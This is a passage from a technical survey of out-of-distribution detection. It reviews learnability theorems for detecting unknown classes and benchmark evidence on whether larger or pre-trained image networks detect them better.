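Every method so far assumes something about what unknown inputs are like. Learning theorists make such assumptions part of the problem definition by specifying which unknown classes could occur. They then ask whether any method could learn to detect those classes from known data alone.

### What counts as learning to detect

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, give the fullest treatment, extending the conference paper *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022). In their setting, a learner receives n labelled examples from the known distribution p and none from the unknown distribution q. It knows a family of pairs (p, q) that could occur, but not which pair it faces. From the examples it must produce a detector h that accepts or rejects each input. If a share π of the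 inputs in use are unknown, the detector's risk is

R(h) = (1−π) · P(h rejects a known input) + π · P(h accepts an unknown input).

The full version also counts mistakes between known classes. Detection is learnable in the family if some learner A has an error limit ε(n) that shrinks to zero as n grows, such that for every pair in the family and every π,

E[R(A(S))] − min_h R(h) ≤ ε(n).

Here S is the training set and the minimum is over the detectors available to the learner. For AUROC, the learner produces a score instead, and the gap between its AUROC and the best available AUROC must shrink in the same way. This criterion does not depend on the share π.

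Under this definition, a detector can make errors, but its performance must approach that of the best available detector, even for the worst pair in the family. Ordinary classification can meet this requirement for every possible distribution if the classifiers have a finite VC dimension (the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way). Detection can't meet it for every distribution, so every positive result depends on a restricted family.

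### Overlap between known and unknown inputs

The two-Gaussian example shows why overlap is a problem. Suppose the family allows two unknown classes. Class A, described earlier, has density 2p(x) for positive x and zero elsewhere, and class B is its mirror image on the negative side. The training data come from p in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which class will appear.

The best score against class A only checks the sign of x, and the reverse of that score is best against class B. But an equal mixture of A and B is exactly the known distribution, and no score can separate a distribution from itself. For any score s,

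½·AUROC(s; A) + ½·AUROC(s; B) = 0.5.

Any score the learner chooses therefore does no better than guessing against at least one of the two classes, and more training data cannot help. Fang and colleagues prove that this kind of failure is unavoidable if the family contains every pair. The only requirement on the available scores is that two of them rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

Risk causes a further problem, even if class A is the only possible unknown class and the learner knows its density. Accepting everything has a risk of π, while rejecting all positive inputs has a risk of (1−π)/2. The first is better if π is below one third and the second if π is above it. A learner that does not know π can't choose a detector that is best in both cases. Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test: for a single pair, detection is learnable exactly when the lowest possible risk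 equals

(1−π) · (lowest risk on known inputs) + π · (lowest risk on unknown inputs)

for every π. Accepting everything makes no mistakes on known inputs and rejecting everything makes none on unknown inputs, so this sum is zero. With overlap, the lowest possible risk is above zero for any π between 0 and 1, and the test fails.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) point out in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that some families with overlap become learnable if π is fixed and known in advance. This removes the difficulty with risk in the last example, but it does not help with the choice between classes A and B.

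These arguments apply to both generative and discriminative learners. Even a generative classifier that knew p(x) and every p(x|y) exactly could not choose between A and B.

### Classes that never overlap

One could object that photographs of dogs and cats do not overlap, since a person can tell them apart. Suppose then that the family contains every pair of distributions with disjoint supports, where the support of a distribution is the region in which its inputs can occur.

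Fang and colleagues show that detection is still not learnable if the available detectors have a finite VC dimension, at least one of them accepts infinitely many inputs, and each input is rejected by at least one of them. Neural networks normally meet all three conditions when the set of possible inputs is infinite. Fang and colleagues also prove that a large enough network can make detection learnable in this family if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. This result applies to fully connected networks and to detectors that threshold the maximum softmax probability (MSP) or energy of such a network.

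Digital images are finite in number, so this might seem to settle the matter in favour of detection. But there are about 10^7398 possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10. With finitely many inputs, a learner can succeed by memorising its training set and rejecting everything else. It never accepts an unknown input, and the expected share of known inputs that it rejects is at most

(number of possible inputs) / (e·n), where e ≈ 2.718.

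That limit is useful only when the number of examples is comparable to the number of possible images.

Real networks are also far too small. For AUROC, Fang and colleagues prove that detection fails once the number of possible inputs reaches

(28d + 14) · log(14d + 7),

where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the scores can make between inputs, and the scores can rank any chosen input lowest. Even if d were a trillion, this number would be below 10^15.

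The family of all disjoint pairs is very demanding because it allows an unknown class to occupy any gap in the known data, however small. Fang and colleagues also study narrower families. In one, only finitely many known distributions are possible and inputs are bounded. Detection is then learnable under risk exactly when, for each known distribution, a single detector is nearly the best on both known inputs and every permitted unknown distribution. When this condition holds, the error bound shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. This setting fits a researcher with a fixed list of datasets, but known data cannot confirm the condition on unknown distributions.

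In another of their families, known and unknown inputs together fill a finite input space, with a density that stays between fixed limits. Detection is again learnable if the available detectors include a perfect one and are not too flexible. In this family, any region without known inputs must contain unknown ones, a much stronger assumption than a designer could usually make about photographs.

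### Letting the sample size depend on the data

Garov and Chaudhuri relax the definition. Their uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every pair in the family, as in Fang and colleagues' definition. In non-uniform learnability, the learner draws examples from the known classes until it decides to stop, so the number of examples may depend on the distribution. It must eventually stop with a detector whose risk is within a chosen ε of the minimum, and may fail to do so with probability at most δ.

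Disjoint supports are not enough even for this. Suppose known inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] except for a tiny interval around a point y, and every unknown input is exactly y. However many examples the learner draws, the interval can be so small that the learner probably won't detect it. Any point the learner accepts could then be y.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learner can keep its expected risk below π(1−π) for all such pairs. Averaging over the possible positions of y gives a stronger limit. A detector that accepts a share a of the interval has an average risk of about πa + (1−π)(1−a), which is never below the smaller of π and 1−π. No learner is therefore guaranteed to beat the better of two trivial detectors, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything.

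The example also refutes a conjecture from the 2022 paper, which was roughly that detection is learnable if the detectors are learnable in ordinary classification and always include one that is nearly the best on known and unknown inputs at once. Here, detectors that each accept all of [0, 1] except one point would be enough. Their VC dimension is 1, so they are learnable in ordinary classification, but the learner cannot find the right one for detection.

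The table gives Garov and Chaudhuri's results for families that contain every pair satisfying the stated assumption.

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than τ apart | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a bounded size |
| Disjoint supports, smooth known or unknown density | Yes | Yes, if the known region has a bounded size |
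| Disjoint supports, convex known region | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex known region, known distribution has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions, even if the known region has a bounded size |

The learner must know the gap τ, the limits on smoothness and any bound on size in advance.

### Accepting only what no unknown class could produce

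The positive results rest on a cautious procedure. Given a training set S, the learner considers every pair in the family whose known distribution could have produced S. It accepts an input only if none of those pairs allows an unknown input there:

accept x if x lies outside the support of q for every pair (p, q) consistent with S.

The true pair is always one of those considered, so the detector never accepts an unknown input. It can err only by rejecting a known one.

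Suppose inputs are points on a line, and every known input is more than τ = 0.5 from every unknown input. If a training example lies at 1.2, no unknown input can lie between 0.7 and 1.7. The learner cannot rule out that an input more than 0.5 from every training example belongs to an unknown class, so the procedure accepts exactly the inputs within 0.5 of a training example.

Suppose one known class is uniform on [−3, −1] and another, equally common, is uniform on [1, 3]. The detector accepts inputs within 0.5 of a training example. With training examples at −2.8, −1.3, 1.2, 1.9 and 2.7, it accepts [−3.3, −2.3], [−1.8, −0.8] and [0.7, 3.2]. It wrongly rejects known inputs between −2.3 and −1.8, which are an eighth of all known inputs. One more training example at −2 would make it accept them. The detector rejects an unknown class around 0 if that class lies more than 0.5 from both known classes.

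How many examples does this take? If the known region has a diameter of at most R in n dimensions, the learner can divide the space around it into M < (2√n·R/τ)^n small cubes, each with a diameter of τ. A training example anywhere in a cube makes the detector accept the whole cube. Cubes that each hold less than ε/M of the known probability hold less than ε between them, so the learner can afford to miss those. After N examples, the chance of missing any particular larger cube is at most exp(−εN/M), and there are at most M of them. It is therefore enough to have

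N = (M/ε) · log(M/δ).

The printed sample size has ε in place of δ inside the logarithm, which would make the chance of failure ε.

On the line, with R = 6 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives M = 24 and about 3,000 examples. About 40 would be enough for the two uniform classes, but the formula must also hold for known distributions that put a little probability in regions a small sample could miss.

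The guarantee weakens quickly as the dimension grows. For a gap one tenth as wide as the known region, M is about 10^14 in eight dimensions and over 10^9000 for the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph. Real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so a detector may need far fewer examples than this, but the theorem alone gives no practical assurance for images.

### Why bounded size matters

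Without a limit on the size of the known region, no fixed number of examples is enough, even with a gap. Suppose inputs can occur at 3N points on a line, each 2τ from the next. Known inputs are uniform over 2N of these points and unknown inputs over the other N. After N examples, the learner has seen at most half of the known points, and nothing distinguishes the rest from the unknown ones. If it accepts every unseen point, it accepts all unknown inputs. If it rejects every unseen point, it rejects at least half of known inputs. Its expected risk in the worst case is therefore at least

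min(π, (1−π)/2).

Garov and Chaudhuri call the general result a no-free-lunch theorem, after a similar theorem about ordinary classification. It applies when a family can divide arbitrarily large sets of points into known and unknown in every possible way, and can move probability freely within each region. If one input in ten is unknown, the limit is 0.1, which is also the risk of accepting every input.

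A non-uniform learner avoids this problem by continuing to draw examples. Most of the probability of any particular known distribution lies within some finite distance, even if the learner doesn't know that distance beforehand. The procedure never accepts unknown inputs, so the learner can decide when to stop by measuring its false rejections on fresh known examples. Non-uniform learnability is therefore more useful in practice than its name suggests, provided the assumed gap exists.

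### Smoothness and convexity in place of a gap

Smoothness can replace a fixed gap. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how quickly a density f can change:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C·‖x − y‖^γ.

If the known and unknown classes have disjoint supports and the unknown density is smooth, the unknown density is zero at every known input and at most C·r^γ within a distance r of one. Small enough regions around the training examples therefore contain few unknown inputs, which supports a distance-based detector. If the known density is smooth instead, it must be low near any unknown input. A detector can then safely accept inputs where the known density is clearly high, which supports a density threshold.

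This is a rare positive result for near OOD, since the supports can come arbitrarily close. But the smoothness of q, like the width of the gap, depends on the unknown class and cannot be determined from training data. The smoothness of p is easier to examine, although no finite sample can confirm it. The two-Gaussian example falls outside these theorems because a Gaussian density is never zero, so every unknown class overlaps with the known ones. A simple detector can still work well on many members of a family that is not learnable, and in this example density detected the wide class with an AUROC of 0.97.

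If the known region is convex, the learner can accept the convex hull of its examples, which is the smallest convex region that contains them all. This fails if most of the probability lies on the boundary. For a disc with nearly all its known inputs on the rim, the hull of any finite sample is a polygon that touches the rim only at its corners. Requiring a density rules this case out, because the boundary of a convex region has no volume. Convexity is also a poor assumption for several classes taken together. In the example on the line, the hull of all the training examples would include 0, where an unknown class might lie, so a detector would need a separate hull for each class.

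### Guarantees for particular scores

Some papers give guarantees for a specific score under stronger assumptions. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* takes Gaussian known classes with a shared covariance matrix, and one Gaussian unknown class with the same covariance. Its score, GEM, is

log Σₖ exp(−½·d_k(x)²),

where d_k(x) is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of class k. With equally common classes, this is the log density plus a constant.

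To measure separation, the paper subtracts the average of exp(GEM) on unknown inputs from its average on known ones. In one arrangement, the centres of K known classes all lie at a distance r from the unknown centre, in directions at right angles to each other. The difference is then proportional to

(1 − u)·(1 − (K−1)u), with u = exp(−r²/4).

It is positive only if r is above 2√log(K−1), which is 2.96 for 10 classes and 4.29 for 100. More known classes therefore require a larger distance. In simulations, detection also improved with distance and got worse with more classes.

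Detection also got worse as the number of dimensions grew, even though the distance stayed fixed at 10. This happens because the score is a density. The likelihood ratio here depends only on an input's position along the K directions from the unknown centre to the known ones, so extra dimensions would not affect it. On real images, GEM's theoretical advantage over the Mahalanobis distance made practically no difference. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the average FPR95 was 57.03% for GEM and 57.01% for the Mahalanobis distance.

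*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) assumes that the average scores of unknown and known inputs differ by at least Δ. If known scores have a standard deviation of σ, a threshold halfway across that gap rejects at most

4σ²/Δ²

of known inputs, or 4% when Δ is ten times σ. The proof relies on σ shrinking during training, as features within each class become more alike. But it does not limit how widely unknown scores spread, so it does not bound how many unknown inputs the detector accepts. It also assumes the very difference between known and unknown scores that is in doubt for a new class.

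### The assumptions behind practical methods

The table matches the main families of methods to the assumptions they make in effect.

| Method | Assumption | Far OOD | Near OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from training examples or class averages | A gap in feature space | Often plausible | Fails if the classes share features |
| Density threshold | Known inputs have higher density than unknown ones | Plausible for some features, but false for house numbers in pixel space | Doubtful |
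| Logit scores | Unknown inputs produce weaker or more even logits | Often plausible, but not guaranteed | Fails if the logits are alike |
| Stand-in examples | The stand-ins cover the unknown classes | Plausible with broad data | Plausible only with stand-ins close to the known classes |
| Joint models | The representation keeps what distinguishes unknown inputs | Often plausible | Depends on what the encoder discards |

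Distance methods match the theory most closely. Fang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour detection is consistent for far out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, meaning its risk approaches the best possible as data accumulate. This requires a fixed gap between known and unknown classes, a closed and bounded input space, and known classes that are learnable in the ordinary sense. Bounding open space risk alone does not guarantee consistency.

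Fang and colleagues also present their theorems as support for MSP and energy scores. This support is limited because the theorems concern whether some learner could choose suitable network weights, and don't show that ordinary training on class labels will find them.

Stand-ins change the problem because they give the learner examples meant to resemble q. Li and colleagues found that stand-ins helped only when they closely resembled q.

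Near-OOD classes can be distinct from known classes as images but overlap with them in a network's features. Photographs of dogs and cats are distinct, for example, but their features overlapped heavily in Li and colleagues' network. A theorem that assumes a gap between photographs therefore does not guarantee that a detector can separate the classes using only features. Fang and colleagues suggest that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they leave the theory of near OOD open. *BootOOD* (2025) describes detecting semantically similar classes, such as unseen bird species, as an open practical problem.

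Overlap also affects systems that run a detector first and a classifier second. Garov and Chaudhuri give an example with two equally common known classes and an unknown class, all uniform on [0, 1], where 40% of inputs are unknown. A detector that minimises its own risk accepts everything, because 60% of inputs are known. The classifier must then guess between two identical classes, so the system is wrong 70% of the time, whereas rejecting everything would be wrong 60% of the time. When the supports are disjoint, a good detector and a good classifier combine into a good system.

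Detectors can do better on benchmarks than these theorems suggest because nobody chooses the unknown class to defeat the detector. Garov and Chaudhuri propose studying average risk over a family of unknown classes instead of the worst case, though this requires a judgement about how likely each class is. They also propose letting the learner see a batch of unlabelled inputs from actual use, which could help estimate π, since π cannot be estimated from the training data.

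## Whether larger and more accurate models solve the problem

The theorems rule out guarantees against every possible unknown class, but a detector only has to handle the ones it encounters. If a good enough network handles most of those, better models might solve the problem in practice. They might also make it worse, because a network that fits its known classes very closely might discard all other information about its inputs.

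### Accuracy on known classes

In *Open-Set Recognition*, Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) compared accuracy on known classes with AUROC for detecting unknown ones. They trained a small convolutional network on the benchmarks that Neal and colleagues had used, with the ordinary softmax loss and with two versions of ARPL. ARPL, one of the best specialised methods at the time, learns a point in feature space for each class to represent everything outside that class. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

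Part of that correlation comes from pooling datasets, because digits are easier than photographs on both measures. Vaze and colleagues avoided this in a second test by keeping the data fixed. They took networks from several families that classify ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and tested them on 1,000 other classes close in meaning to the known ones and another 1,000 that were less similar. The correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Within the ResNet family alone, it was at least 0.99 for both.

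They then tried to improve detection just by training the classifier better, with more epochs, stronger image augmentation and softened labels. The table gives AUROCs. The last two columns show results for the counterfactual-image method and ARPL with generated examples after similar improvements.

| Data | MSP, earlier training | MSP, better training | Maximum logit, better training | Counterfactual images, better training | ARPL, better training |
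|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.978 | 0.986 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.992 |
| SVHN | 0.886 | 0.960 | 0.971 | 0.899 | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.901 | 0.936 | 0.872 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-10, with 10 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.956 | 0.979 | 0.911 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10, with 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100 | 0.805 | 0.940 | 0.965 | 0.903 | 0.967 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.577 | 0.827 | 0.830 | 0.626 | 0.825 |

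Better training improved results far more than changing the score did. The maximum logit and ARPL perform almost equally well, and counterfactual images, which did better than the MSP in every row of the original comparison, now do worse in every row. Some earlier progress in open-set recognition was therefore probably progress in training classifiers. OpenHybrid's published 0.950 on CIFAR-10 is still higher than any figure in the CIFAR-10 row. Vaze and colleagues could not reproduce it, but they trained for far fewer passes over the data.

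Their explanation for the correlation relies on calibration. With unlimited data, minimising the softmax loss gives probabilities that match how often the classifier is right, so a more accurate network should have more trustworthy confidence. But calibration only concerns inputs from known classes. In the two-Gaussian example, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as possible, yet its largest class probability is worse than guessing at detecting inputs from either unknown class. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis may be a better explanation, if more accurate networks have learned more features that an unknown object can fail to activate.

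### The Semantic Shift Benchmark

Vaze and colleagues also doubted that the usual benchmarks measure how well networks detect new classes. A network trained only on aeroplanes, cars, ships and trucks might reject a picture of a bee because of the picture's colours and textures, without having learned what separates one class from another.

Three parts of their Semantic Shift Benchmark each cover one kind of object: 200 species of bird, 196 models of car and 100 variants of aircraft. Half the classes in each part are known. Vaze and colleagues used labelled attributes, such as bill shape, to measure how closely each unknown class resembles a known one. The fourth part consists of the two ImageNet test sets described above, which they chose by distance in ImageNet's tree of categories.

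The table gives AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on three of the four parts, with easier and harder unknown classes.

| Known classes | Maximum logit, easier | ARPL, easier | Maximum logit, harder | ARPL, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 0.883 | 0.835 | 0.793 | 0.755 |
| 50 aircraft variants | 0.907 | 0.870 | 0.823 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.787 | 0.793 | 0.728 | 0.740 |

The ordinary classifier again performs about as well as the other method, but neither is reliable on the harder classes. Detection also depends much more on how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones than on how many unknown classes there are. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 random unknown classes lowered the AUROC on ImageNet by about 0.006, whereas choosing unknown classes closer to the known ones lowered it by 0.05 to 0.06.

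### Pre-training on broad data

A network can also learn from a large, varied collection of images before it sees the known classes. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) tested this in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, with CIFAR-100 as the known data and CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. After pre-training on ImageNet-21K, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with about 0.85 for OpenHybrid, the best earlier method. The researchers also tried the task themselves and scored about the same as the transformer.

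All the networks below had the same pre-training images, and all but the last had their labels too.

| Network | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller ResNet | 87.0% | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| Larger ResNet | 91.6% | 0.901 | 0.837 |
| Vision transformer | 91.0% | 0.955 | 0.919 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 0.931 | 0.888 |
| Vision transformer, pre-training without labels | 89.0% | 0.888 | 0.813 |

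The larger ResNet classifies slightly more accurately than any of the transformers, but even the transformer with early stopping detects unknown images better than the ResNet does, so accuracy alone does not explain these results.

The models had probably already seen the "unknown" classes, though. CIFAR-10 classes such as cats, dogs, ships and trucks were missing from the labelled CIFAR-100 data, but ImageNet-21K, used in pre-training, contains labelled pictures of them. The last two rows suggest that labels matter, since the two transformers are about equally accurate but the one pre-trained without labels is worse at detecting the unknown classes. However, that transformer had no pre-training labels for any class, not just the CIFAR-10 ones, and it still saw the pictures.

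Other results have the same problem. Vaze and colleagues noticed that a vision transformer did not follow the trend they found on ImageNet, and pointed out that its pre-training had included the supposedly unseen classes. The gain that Li and colleagues found from pre-training on ImageNet-21K has the same weakness.

Fort and colleagues' experiment on bacteria is cleaner because none of the unknown classes were in the pre-training data. The known classes were ten kinds of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the unknown ones were 60 kinds discovered after 2016. They pre-trained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of DNA sequences, using the known bacteria and unlabelled sequences that included other bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 0.77, compared with 0.65 for an earlier convolutional network without pre-training. The architecture changed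 too, so pre-training may not account for all of the improvement, and 0.77 is still far from reliable.

Two further experiments show how much a little information about the unknown classes improves detection. With one labelled image of each CIFAR-10 class, the AUROC on the CIFAR task rose to 0.987. Fort and colleagues also tried CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions, which can classify a picture by comparing it with class names. With only the CIFAR-100 names, its AUROC was 0.69, and adding the names of the ten unknown classes raised it to 0.95. CLIP's features already distinguished most of the unknown images from the known ones, but the names were needed to identify the relevant differences.

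### The error that remains at larger scale

Li and colleagues tested whether scale removes the overlap between the features of known and unknown classes. They compared twelve networks, ranging from ResNet-18 to ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained without labels on internet-scale image data. They used ImageNet's classes as the known classes and took the unknown images from ImageNet-OOD.

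The oracle, which learns from labelled unknown images, still had an error (1 − AUROC) of over 5% with the largest network. The error fell very slowly as the networks grew. It was still falling at the largest one, which dates from 2023, so the experiment doesn't show how low the error would be with newer encoders.

Li and colleagues tested six practical detection scores on each network, including the Mahalanobis distance, the maximum logit and ViM. Even the best score for each network did considerably worse than the oracle. Most of this gap again comes from features that don't help with the unknown images in question.

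At a fixed threshold, larger networks accept fewer unknown images, but their errors are still large. When the MSP threshold was set to accept 95% of known images, a ResNet-18 accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images, a ResNet-50 accepted 77%, and the largest network accepted 56%. With the maximum logit instead of the MSP, the largest network accepted 45%.

Li and colleagues plotted the accuracy of 54 networks against the AUROC of the MSP. The relationship was nearly linear up to about 75% accuracy on ImageNet. Above that, the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD varied much more between networks of similar accuracy, and depended more on their pre-training data.

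### Confident acceptance with a stronger encoder

A better network may also be more confident when it is wrong. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) looked only at unknown inputs that the classifier assigns to a known class with a probability of at least 0.9, and measured the share that the detector accepts. These mistakes can do the most harm, because a system that sends only doubtful cases to a person would let them through.

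On the aircraft part of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, replacing a ResNet-50 encoder with DINOv2 raised the share of known images that the system accepted and labelled correctly from 10% to 50% with an MSP threshold. But the share of unknown images with confident predictions that the system accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. With the energy score, the share of these unknown images accepted rose from 93% to 98%.

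This is weak evidence that stronger encoders make detection worse. A system that gets only 10% of known images right is a poor baseline, and the two encoders ran at default thresholds rather than equal rejection rates. The measure is also very sensitive to the threshold, since any MSP threshold of 0.9 or lower accepts every confident unknown image by definition.

A second comparison fixes the rejection rate, but uses only DINOv2. The table gives the share of confidently classified unknown images that were accepted. EGUR-A, the method Chen and colleagues propose, runs several checks on whether nearby training examples give enough support to the predicted class in particular. It then combines the weakest result with a residual like ViM's.

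| Known classes | Known images rejected | MSP | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 bird species | 41% | 26% | 33% | 25% | 20% |
| 50 aircraft variants | 70% | 33% | 47% | 10% | 7% |
| 500 ImageNet classes | 24% | 85% | 44% | 36% | 34% |

Confident mistakes persist with a strong encoder, even when the detector rejects a large share of known images. On the aircraft images, the system rejects seven in ten known images, which few operators would accept. EGUR-A's lead over ViM on these images also disappears when all unknown images are counted, since EGUR-A accepts 8.8% of them and ViM accepts 7.8%.

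With a linear classifier on DINOv2's fixed features, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.565 on the aircraft classes. In the earlier results on the same classes, Vaze and colleagues' much smaller ResNet-50, trained on the aircraft themselves, reached 0.823 on the harder unknown classes and 0.907 on the easier ones. A large general encoder evidently does not remove the need to learn the distinctions between the known classes.

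### Whether any score wins everywhere

If one score were best for every network, a designer could choose it once and wait for better models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 scores on VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and on a pre-trained vision transformer. They used three training methods for the convolutional network, four sets of known classes, and six unknown datasets sorted into near, middle and far by distance in CLIP's features. For each combination, they looked for the group of best-performing scores that a statistical test could not tell apart.

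Which score worked best depended on both the network and how far the test dataset was from the training data. On VGG-13, energy and the maximum logit did best on near datasets, while scores based on class centres, decision boundaries and neighbouring training examples did best on more distant ones. On the transformer, the best scores were mostly those that measure how poorly an input's features can be reconstructed from the main directions of variation in the training features. Ordinary class probabilities were best only at spotting mistakes on known classes. On ImageNet, a Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to equal length came first most often, but in only 34% of comparisons.

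All six unknown datasets show scenes, textures or house numbers, so even the study's "near" group is not very near, and the study provides little evidence about detecting new species of bird. The lack of a universal winner is more striking because even these easier cases did not produce one.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict which scores would work well from a network's features, using eight measures of how tightly each class clusters and how evenly the classes spread out. They trained their predictor on VGG-13 networks and used it to shortlist about eight of the 22 scores for each ResNet-18. The best score on this shortlist came much closer to the best overall than any single fixed score did. Some of that advantage comes from taking the best of about eight scores, although random shortlists of the same size did worse. Finding the best score on a shortlist still requires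 examples of unknown inputs. On ImageNet networks and vision transformers, the predicted shortlists were no better than random ones.

They also describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues that compared 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different recipes. Average detection AUROC rose with accuracy up to the level of the original recipe, then fell slightly for recipes that gained accuracy through strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of training images. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, also mention an inverse relationship between accuracy and detection on large datasets. Higher accuracy therefore helps detection in some cases, but the training method also matters.

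### How the choice of benchmark affects the answer

*OpenOOD* (2022) compared many methods on the same tests, including open-set splits of MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Using common tests prevents researchers from choosing favourable datasets, but the results still depend on what the tests contain.

Most methods look better than they are when tested on far OOD images. In 2021, with CIFAR-100 as the known data, several detectors already reached an AUROC of almost 0.99 on house numbers, while the best figure on CIFAR-10 photographs was 0.85. An average over many far datasets and a few near ones can therefore be high even when detection of similar classes is poor.

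Some test sets also contain objects from the known classes, so a detector is penalized for correctly accepting them. NINCO, a test set for ImageNet classifiers, uses images inspected by hand to exclude such objects. ImageNet-OOD, by William Yang, Byron Zhang and Olga Russakovsky, likewise leaves out classes that overlap in meaning with the known ones.

Mixing covariate shift with new classes can change which method looks best. When the known images come from ImageNet and the unknown ones from Places, both the classes and the look of the images change. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects with a ResNet-50. The first row below gives the AUROC for detecting artistic renderings of known ImageNet classes, and the other rows give AUROCs for detecting new classes.

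| Inputs to detect | MSP | Maximum logit |
|---|---|---|
| Renderings of known classes | 0.805 | 0.867 |
| New ImageNet classes, easier | 0.802 | 0.803 |
| New ImageNet classes, harder | 0.750 | 0.751 |
| New bird species, easier | 0.881 | 0.883 |
| New bird species, harder | 0.794 | 0.793 |

The maximum logit is clearly better at flagging renderings, which a good classifier should arguably accept, but it has no real advantage on new classes. Of the two changes Vaze and colleagues made to the ordinary classifier, better training therefore still helps, while the new score adds little.

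On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure raised the MSP's average AUROC over six unknown datasets from 0.934 to 0.986, but it reduced AUROC on the Semantic Shift Benchmark. There, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had an average AUROC of 0.841 using the maximum logit. Outlier exposure lowered this to 0.808 when the outliers came from Places and to 0.711 when they came from a large collection of web photographs. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement on CIFAR-10 largely to outliers whose features overlapped with those of the test images.

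AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it can also hide errors at the threshold in use. In Chen and colleagues' results on the bird species with DINOv2 features, the order of three methods by AUROC is the opposite of their order by errors at the threshold.

| Method | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.852 | 82% |
| ViM | 0.826 | 62% |
| EGUR-A | 0.806 | 49% |

An operator who must accept 95% of known birds would want the method with the lowest AUROC.

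After these corrections, accuracy is still modestly linked to detection. Vaze and colleagues found the link in ResNets trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and tested on new classes in similar photographs. Li and colleagues' figures at a fixed threshold also support it, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images accepted fell by only about six percentage points when a ResNet-50 replaced a ResNet-18. At that rate, making the network deeper would solve the problem only slowly.

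The CIFAR result doesn't measure how well a network detects classes it has never seen, but pre-training also improved detection on the bacteria, where the test classes were absent from training. DINOv2's remaining error is harder to dismiss, because its training on internet images probably included many of the ImageNet-OOD classes, which should have made them easier to detect.
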